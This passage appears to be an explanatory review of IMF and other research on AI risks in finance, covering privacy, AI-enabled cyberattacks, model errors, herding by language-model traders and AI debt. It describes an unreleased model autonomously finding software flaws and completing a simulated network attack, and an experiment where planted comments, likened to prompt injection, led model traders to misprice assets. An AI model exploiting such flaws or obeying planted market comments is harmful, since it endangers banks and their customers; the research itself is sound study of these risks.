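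Staff can give data away more directly by typing them into a public chatbot. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa explain that chatbot providers used people's inputs for training unless users opted out, and that several providers said they could not guarantee confidentiality. An employee who pasted in a client's file to get a summary might give it to the provider, and possibly to other users later. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and several other large banks reportedly barred staff from using ChatGPT, and Italy banned it temporarily in 2023 over possible breaches of data protection law.

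An enterprise system can keep those inputs inside the firm, but it may still collect personal information that the bank needed consent to use. This risk arises because the system can draw on many sources, including social media, which is part of what makes it useful for credit assessment and fraud detection. The firm's confidential files also become an attractive target for attackers once one model can access them all.

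Synthetic data are another remedy. A bank can train a fraud detector on invented transactions without exposing customers' data. Small firms with few records can also get training data more cheaply, and developers can add examples of groups or events that are rare in the real data. But the model that generates the data may copy the biases and gaps of the records it learned from. If it misses a rare type of fraud, detectors trained on its output may miss it too. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa say it is unclear how far generative AI passes on its own errors, and they worry that the complexity of the process could hide the problem from the bank.

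The IMF's claim that synthetic data "cannot be attributed to any person or group" is too confident about privacy. A generator trained on real customers' records can memorise them, as other models can, and reproduce a real record among the invented ones. A bank would need to check the output against the original records before sharing it.

### AI in the hands of attackers

"Powering the Digital Economy," the 2021 paper, discusses AI mainly as a target of attacks, while "Generative Artificial Intelligence in Finance: Risk Considerations," the 2023 note, also treats it as a tool for deception. In the note, Shabsigh and Boukherouaa expected more sophisticated phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or sending money) and more convincing impersonation through deepfakes (fabricated video, audio or images). A fraudster can use a language model to write careful messages to thousands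 of people, instead of having to choose between sending them all the same crude message and writing a careful one to a single victim.

Three years later, the main concern of IMF staff had shifted to the speed and scale at which AI can find and exploit flaws in software that many institutions share (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026). Their staff note, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, published in June, still discusses fraud, which they fear could damage trust in payments if it becomes widespread.

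Finding a software flaw and working out how to exploit it once took scarce expertise and a lot of time. AI reduces the need for both, so more people can attack more targets before anyone fixes the flaw. Banks run on the same operating systems, cloud services and open-source code, so one flaw can expose many of them at once. Suppose ten banks each use different software and each has a 1 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the chance that all ten occur in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, which is practically zero. If all ten banks instead depend on a single program with a 1 percent chance of a flaw that exposes every user, each bank's risk is still 1 percent, but the chance that all ten are breached together rises to 1 percent.

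Adrian and colleagues support the argument about speed with figures from the security company CrowdStrike. Activity by attackers who use AI rose 89 percent between 2024 and 2025, and the average time an intruder took to move from the first compromised machine to others fell to 29 minutes. They also cite data from the website Zero Day Clock showing that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use in an attack has shortened markedly since 2018. A growing share of exploited flaws are "zero-days", which attackers use on or before the day of disclosure.

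These figures are consistent with the argument but do not prove that AI is the cause. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and part of the 89 percent could reflect better detection. If Zero Day Clock groups flaws by year of disclosure, its recent averages will also look too short, because a flaw disclosed this spring cannot yet have taken two years to exploit. The note adds in a footnote that the vast majority of detected attacks used no malicious software and moved through authorised routes. This suggests that stolen passwords and deceived employees, which were the concern in 2023, remain at least as important as software flaws.

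The note's evidence about what AI can do is stronger. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from public release because of its hacking abilities. In internal tests, the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. It scored 84 percent on a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 15.2 percent for the previous leading model. The UK AI Security Institute confirmed that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network without human help.

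The model's abilities came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for this purpose, so other developers can expect them too. OpenAI announced broadly similar models shortly after Anthropic did. Adrian and colleagues conclude that restricting access to a few models will not protect banks for long. Shared weaknesses can also be more fundamental than software flaws. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, though they saw no immediate threat to the public.

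The note identifies five structural vulnerabilities:

- The same AI abilities serve attack and defence, and models increasingly use them without human help.
- Financial firms share infrastructure and software, and rely on a small number of AI and cloud companies.
- Supervision of outside suppliers, operational resilience and AI-specific cyber risks has gaps.
- Poorer countries use the same global technology with fewer defences, and often depend on small software suppliers that are slow to fix flaws.
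- AI is outgrowing the tests and institutions meant to control it. Claude Mythos Preview scored 100 percent on one standard cybersecurity test, which therefore says little about how much further its abilities go.

### Defence at machine speed

Adrian and colleagues also regard AI as essential for defence. It can spot unusual network activity, detect stolen accounts and payment fraud, isolate compromised systems, find flaws before attackers do, and give managers better reports on cyber risk. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave technology and financial companies restricted access to its model for defensive work, along with $100 million in usage credits.

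After a bank finds a flaw, it still has to obtain or write a fix, test it and install it on systems that may be decades old, while an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. Good defensive AI also requires data, skilled staff and access to the best models, which smaller banks and poorer countries may lack. Adrian and colleagues therefore tell banks to assume that some attacks will succeed. A bank can reduce the damage one breach can do, called the "blast radius", by dividing its networks into sealed segments and strictly limiting what each user and program can reach.

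Their seven recommendations are addressed to national authorities.

| Recommendation | What authorities would do |
| --- | --- |
| Update cyber risk surveillance | Include AI-enabled attacks on shared technology when monitoring financial stability |
| Strengthen oversight of AI suppliers | Find out which suppliers many firms depend on, and whether firms could replace them |
| Coordinate across sectors | Prepare jointly with energy, telecommunications and other critical industries |
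| Expand simulation exercises | Test the effects on capital, cash and payments as well as on computer systems |
| Develop disclosure standards | Make financial firms report serious incidents promptly and in a consistent form |
| Coordinate internationally | Make safety tests of AI more comparable and agree on basic safeguards |
| Monitor frontier AI | Ensure that supervisors and firms have enough money, staff and technical skill |

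Most of the seven recommendations extend existing practice, which is consistent with the view that AI makes familiar attacks faster and more frequent. None would directly require banks to install technical controls that limit the damage from a successful attack. That omission is harder to explain, because Adrian and colleagues particularly emphasize those controls. They acknowledge that the controls can be costly and difficult to implement, but they also argue that public intervention is necessary because a bank's private incentive to invest in security may fall short of what society needs.

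## How one model's errors could become a systemic risk

AI can also cost a bank money without an attack if the world has changed since developers trained the model. A credit model keeps applying the patterns it learned, such as a link between missed payments and default, until someone retrains it. Boukherouaa and colleagues write that models adapt reasonably well to gradual change but struggle when a reliable signal suddenly becomes unreliable. They treat staying accurate through such a change as part of robustness.

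Their example is the worst months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans lost jobs in record numbers but credit scores across the country improved, because temporary relief measures kept the distress out of the data used by scoring algorithms. If a lender lets an unemployed borrower skip three payments, for instance, the record shows no missed payment and the score stays high.

A simple scorecard using the same payment records would have made the same mistake, so this case does not show that machine learning is more fragile than older methods. Some of the high scores may have been right, because a borrower who found work before the relief ended could still repay in full. But a lender could not use the scores to tell these borrowers from those who would default as soon as payments resumed.

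Boukherouaa and colleagues want firms to develop models with the quality control of good software. The people who check a model would not be the ones who built it, and the checks would continue after it went into use. But monitoring is slow in lending, because a bank may wait months or years to learn whether a loan was good.

Generative models also hallucinate. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa write that a model can generate confident arguments for a false answer, and that errors can multiply in long conversations. In 2023, researchers did not fully understand why models hallucinate. A bank can compare a credit model's predictions with actual defaults, but no later event will show that a detail in a risk report was invented. Someone has to check the detail, which takes up some of the time the model saved.

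One partial remedy in the 2023 note is to connect the model to a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as which company owns which subsidiary. The language model interprets the question and then takes the answer from the graph. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa still expected hallucination to remain a concern for the foreseeable future.

### From one bank to the whole system

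A bad model at one bank mainly harms that bank, but Boukherouaa and colleagues describe six ways AI could turn such a problem into a risk to the whole financial system.

AI systems are highly specialised, so a few providers may end up serving most of the industry. If many banks run their loan decisions or fraud checks through the same provider, a breakdown there stops that work at all of them at once.

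Banks that use the same providers may also judge borrowers in similar ways, so, as with shared software, they could all fail together. If ten banks have independent credit models, each with a 5 percent chance of failing badly in a recession, the chance that all ten models fail is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion, compared with 5 percent if the banks share one model.

A supervisor who examines banks one at a time can miss this danger. If ten banks switch to a shared model that fails less often than their own, say 2 percent of the time, each bank becomes safer, but the chance of all ten failing together rises from practically nothing to 2 percent. Shared data can have the same effect. New kinds of data, such as social media activity, bring a related risk because the records may not go back far enough to include a recession.

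AI could also strengthen procyclicality, the tendency of lending to reinforce booms and busts. When few borrowers default, banks lend more, and easy credit helps struggling borrowers refinance, so defaults fall further. In a downturn, defaults rise and banks lend less, so fewer struggling borrowers can refinance and more of them default. A model that updates daily can loosen lending standards faster than a credit committee that meets every quarter. If nobody can explain the model's scores, managers may not notice that the standards have changed.

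A rare shock would then be unlike anything in the models' training data. If their predictions are wrong and they automatically sell assets or cut credit, prices fall, and the lower prices cause other firms' models to sell too. The models' errors could also weaken the official response. A central bank that cut interest rates to encourage lending would achieve little if lenders' models kept rejecting borrowers.

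Opaque models also make it harder for firms to predict each other's behavior. A bank that trades with a fund may not know how the fund's model will react in a crisis, so it may demand more collateral or stop trading. Boukherouaa and colleagues say the effect on stability is uncertain. Finally, technology may advance faster than the rules, and the companies that build it may fall outside financial regulation. A supervisor could then question all ten banks in the example but not the company whose model they share.

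### Euphoria, rumours and bank runs

Shabsigh and Boukherouaa expected generative AI to add to these dangers because it makes reports so cheap and easy to produce that firms may rely on them too heavily. During a boom, a model that summarises market opinion will produce optimistic reports, and a bank that lends on the basis of those reports adds to the boom.

False information could spread in a similar way if several firms ask the same provider's model about a company and get the same invented answer, since each may take the others' agreement as confirmation. Trading systems could take on too much risk if developers train them to maximise profit but not to manage risk. If AI advisers tell thousands of clients to sell the same shares, the market may not have enough buyers.

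The 2023 note also raises the possibility that AI-generated rumours could start a bank run. Banks lend out most of the money customers deposit, so even a sound bank cannot repay everyone at once. If it has to sell its loans quickly, it takes a loss and may fail. So even a customer who doubts a rumour has reason to withdraw if others seem likely to believe it. A language model could start such a rumour by mistake, or an attacker could use one to write thousands of convincing false posts.

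Shabsigh and Boukherouaa give no evidence that any of this had happened. Researchers have since tested the idea that AI systems herd.

### Do AI traders herd?

Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a trading experiment that other researchers had run with finance professionals. Participants receive a private clue about an asset's value, see how others have traded, and decide what to do. The models relied mostly on their own clues and were less likely than the professionals to follow the crowd.

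That is good evidence against one kind of herding, in which traders copy each other. But the experiment gave participants clues of their own, while banks that use the same model to read the same news could all make the same trade without copying anyone.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested for this second kind of herding. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and recorded how each would trade. They then removed the part of each model's trades that could be explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value, and compared what was left. The remainders matched more closely in pairs of models that scored higher on general benchmarks. Sharing a developer made no significant difference.

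The match matters because of how errors average out. If each trader's remainder has variance σ², and the average correlation between traders is ρ, the variance of the average over N traders is

(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ².

Adding traders shrinks the part divided by N but leaves ρσ² unchanged. In the experiment, a single model's variance was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010. Averaging over ten traders therefore reduces the variance only to about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if the traders were independent.

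The link with capability is less certain than it appears from the paper's statistics. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not independent observations. The remainders can also include sensible reactions to a price trend or an analyst's opinion, and two good traders should react similarly to those.

Ross and colleagues then built a simulated market with a single asset. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two-thirds. In separate runs, they used copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite as traders, mixed with "noise traders" who bought and sold at random. With all three models, the price stayed closer to the true value as the model's share of the traders rose. When every trader was a language model, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini, 1.69 for Haiku and 2.10 for Sonnet. Sonnet, the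 most capable of the three, did worst because it traded most cautiously.

In a further test, every trader received eight comments each round. When the comments were ordinary market chatter, the models still tracked the true value better than the noise traders, although volatility rose with the models' share. When the comments all claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high, the result reversed, and the error in a market of only language models grew to five to seven times that of a market of noise traders. Sonnet's trades moved the price in the right direction 42 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent under ordinary chatter.

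The test was severe because the models had no independent source to consult and the comments told them to trade on the lower estimate, which is more like a prompt injection attack than a false rumour. Ross and colleagues also ran each condition only three times. The experiment shows that shared false information can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, but not how often that would happen.

Variety among models may not be enough to prevent instability. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports on 15 language models in simulated asset markets. Markets that mixed different models could swing widely without an outside shock, and models that raised their own profits sometimes made prices more volatile.

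Researchers running a simulation know the asset's true value and can change one thing at a time, whereas nobody can rerun a real crash with different traders. But real markets contain many related assets, human traders who learn to exploit predictable machines, and rules that limit losses, and these could make the effects larger or smaller. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), which studies coordination failures such as those that drive bank runs, says that its results "are not forecasts of real-world financial crises".

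### Evidence from real markets

The IMF looked for signs of AI in trading in Chapter 3 of its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, a regular assessment of threats to the world's financial system. Algorithms of all kinds accounted for about 70 percent of US share trading, but funds that used AI to choose their investments managed less than $1 billion.

These funds traded much more often than other exchange-traded funds (funds whose own shares trade on a stock exchange). Three of them traded even more during the market turmoil of March 2020, which is consistent with the fear that AI adds to selling in a crisis. But three funds are a very small sample, and a footnote in the same chapter cites research in which AI-powered mutual funds traded less than funds with human managers.

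IMF staff also studied how fast share prices react when the US Federal Reserve publishes the minutes of its interest-rate meetings. In recent years, the price movement in the first 45 seconds has become a better predictor of the price 15 minutes later. This could mean language models are reading the minutes for traders. However, the comparison uses only 15 releases from each period and divides the periods at 2017, when researchers published the design behind today's language models. Traders did not have models like ChatGPT until years later, so other improvements in trading technology may explain part of the change.

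The chapter has better evidence on older algorithms, which help in calm markets but may withdraw in a crisis. Among 235 US stocks, sudden price jumps became less frequent between 2007 and 2024. But when expected volatility was high, there were fewer signs of high-speed trading, and large investors hid more of their orders, as they tend to do when buyers and sellers are scarce. Many algorithms have loss limits that reduce or stop their trading to protect the firm. If many firms reach their limits at once, other sellers lose those firms as buyers.

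IMF staff also received detailed answers from 27 respondents, including banks, fund managers and academics. Herding and market concentration were among the respondents' biggest worries. They were uncomfortable with letting AI trade without human oversight, and all expected people to stay involved for the next three to five years, especially in large investment decisions. The staff concluded that the risks to financial stability appeared contained for now.

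Their proposals prepare for faster markets:

- Exchanges and regulators should check whether their circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply, still suit AI-driven trading. Badly designed ones can make volatility worse.
- They should review how much collateral traders must post against possible losses.
- Large traders, including hedge funds and other firms that are not banks, should identify themselves to the authorities and report on their activity.
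- Financial firms should regularly map the data, models and computer systems that their AI depends on.

By July 2026, the IMF's Tobias Adrian was more concerned about trading. Similar algorithms had already contributed to the 2010 "Flash Crash", which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, as Ross and colleagues note. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) expects future crashes to come less from coding errors and more from many AI systems reacting to the same information at once. He wants supervisors to include such reactions in their stress tests, which estimate how firms would cope with a crisis. He also thinks well-governed AI could reduce human bias and make decisions more varied.

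### Dependence on a few providers

Market data support the concern about providers more directly. The 2024 chapter shows that three companies held most of the market for cloud infrastructure and that the market for AI software was becoming more concentrated. It also reports that critical cloud disruptions rose from 133.5 hours in 2022 to 205.3 hours in 2023. Two years are too few to establish a trend, and the figures do not show how many banks the disruptions affected.

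The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities from major economies, has reached similar conclusions. Its 2024 report, *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, lists dependence on outside providers among the main vulnerabilities, along with correlated markets, cyber risk and weaknesses in models and data. In an October 2025 follow-up, the Board found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring and lacked good data.

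Some regulators have begun to close the gap that Boukherouaa and colleagues described in 2021. Adrian reports that the European Central Bank and the Bank of England have extended their rules on operational resilience to critical outside suppliers, including AI and cloud companies. He recommends minimum standards for key providers and plans for outages that hit many firms at once. He also warns regulators against favouring a small set of approved providers. The easiest way for a bank to satisfy its supervisor may be to choose the supplier that other banks use, so rules meant to make each bank safer could make banks more dependent on the same supplier.

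*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) goes further, arguing mathematically that monitoring cannot remove the risk from a shared model and that regulators need to limit dependence on any single model before problems occur. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in their own names. Their strongest result, on irreversible harm, assumes that no review can stop the harmful action in time. That assumption may suit an instant payment better than a mortgage, which takes weeks to complete. Their numerical examples are illustrative and do not come from real firms.

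Ross and colleagues doubt that using more providers would solve the main problem, because capable models from different companies behaved alike in their tests. This only partly conflicts with the case for more providers, since a second provider still protects a bank if the first suffers an outage or a cyberattack, though it may offer little protection against mistakes that both companies' models make. A bank could test for such mistakes by giving both models the same difficult cases before relying on one as a backup for the other.

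### Debt and the AI boom

The IMF's most recent warnings are about a fall in the value of AI companies, which could damage the financial system even if every bank's models worked perfectly. Neither of its earlier papers discussed this danger.

Technology companies are spending heavily on data centres and borrowing much of the money. The IMF's managing director, Georgieva (2026), reports in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that the largest cloud companies' share of new investment-grade bonds (those rating agencies consider relatively safe) rose from less than 1 percent to 10 percent in two years. Many of the financing deals are also circular. For example, a cloud company might invest $10 billion in an AI developer that promises to buy $20 billion of computing from it, then borrow against that promise to build a data centre. If the developer's sales disappoint, the cloud company loses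 expected revenue and the value of its investment at the same time, and its lenders hold riskier debt.

IMF staff examined 14 circular AI deals made since 2023. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) estimates that the deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt. In return, the recipients promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue. Jason Wu warned of a "triple whammy" from these deals, according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026).

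In April 2026, IMF staff wrote that the effect of circular financing on financial stability "appears modest currently", but by October, Vamvakidis and Wu listed an AI-driven market correction as one of three key risks. Investors had also borrowed to buy AI shares, so falling prices could force them to sell. Georgieva adds that people in many countries own AI investments, so losses could spread around the world.

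Banks might not be able to absorb every such loss. In the IMF's latest stress test, banks holding 22 percent of global banking assets fell below the capital regulators require, up from 18 percent a year earlier. That test modelled a general economic shock, so it does not measure what an AI crash alone would do.

Vamvakidis and Wu recommend limiting borrowing in the AI sector, partly by requiring banks to hold more capital against their exposure to it and capping its concentration. Georgieva supports similar tools and wants a broader range of investors to help finance AI. Such limits apply to a bank's lending, whether or not the bank uses AI itself. They would be harder to apply to indirect exposure, such as a bank's loan to a private credit fund that has lent to a data-centre developer.
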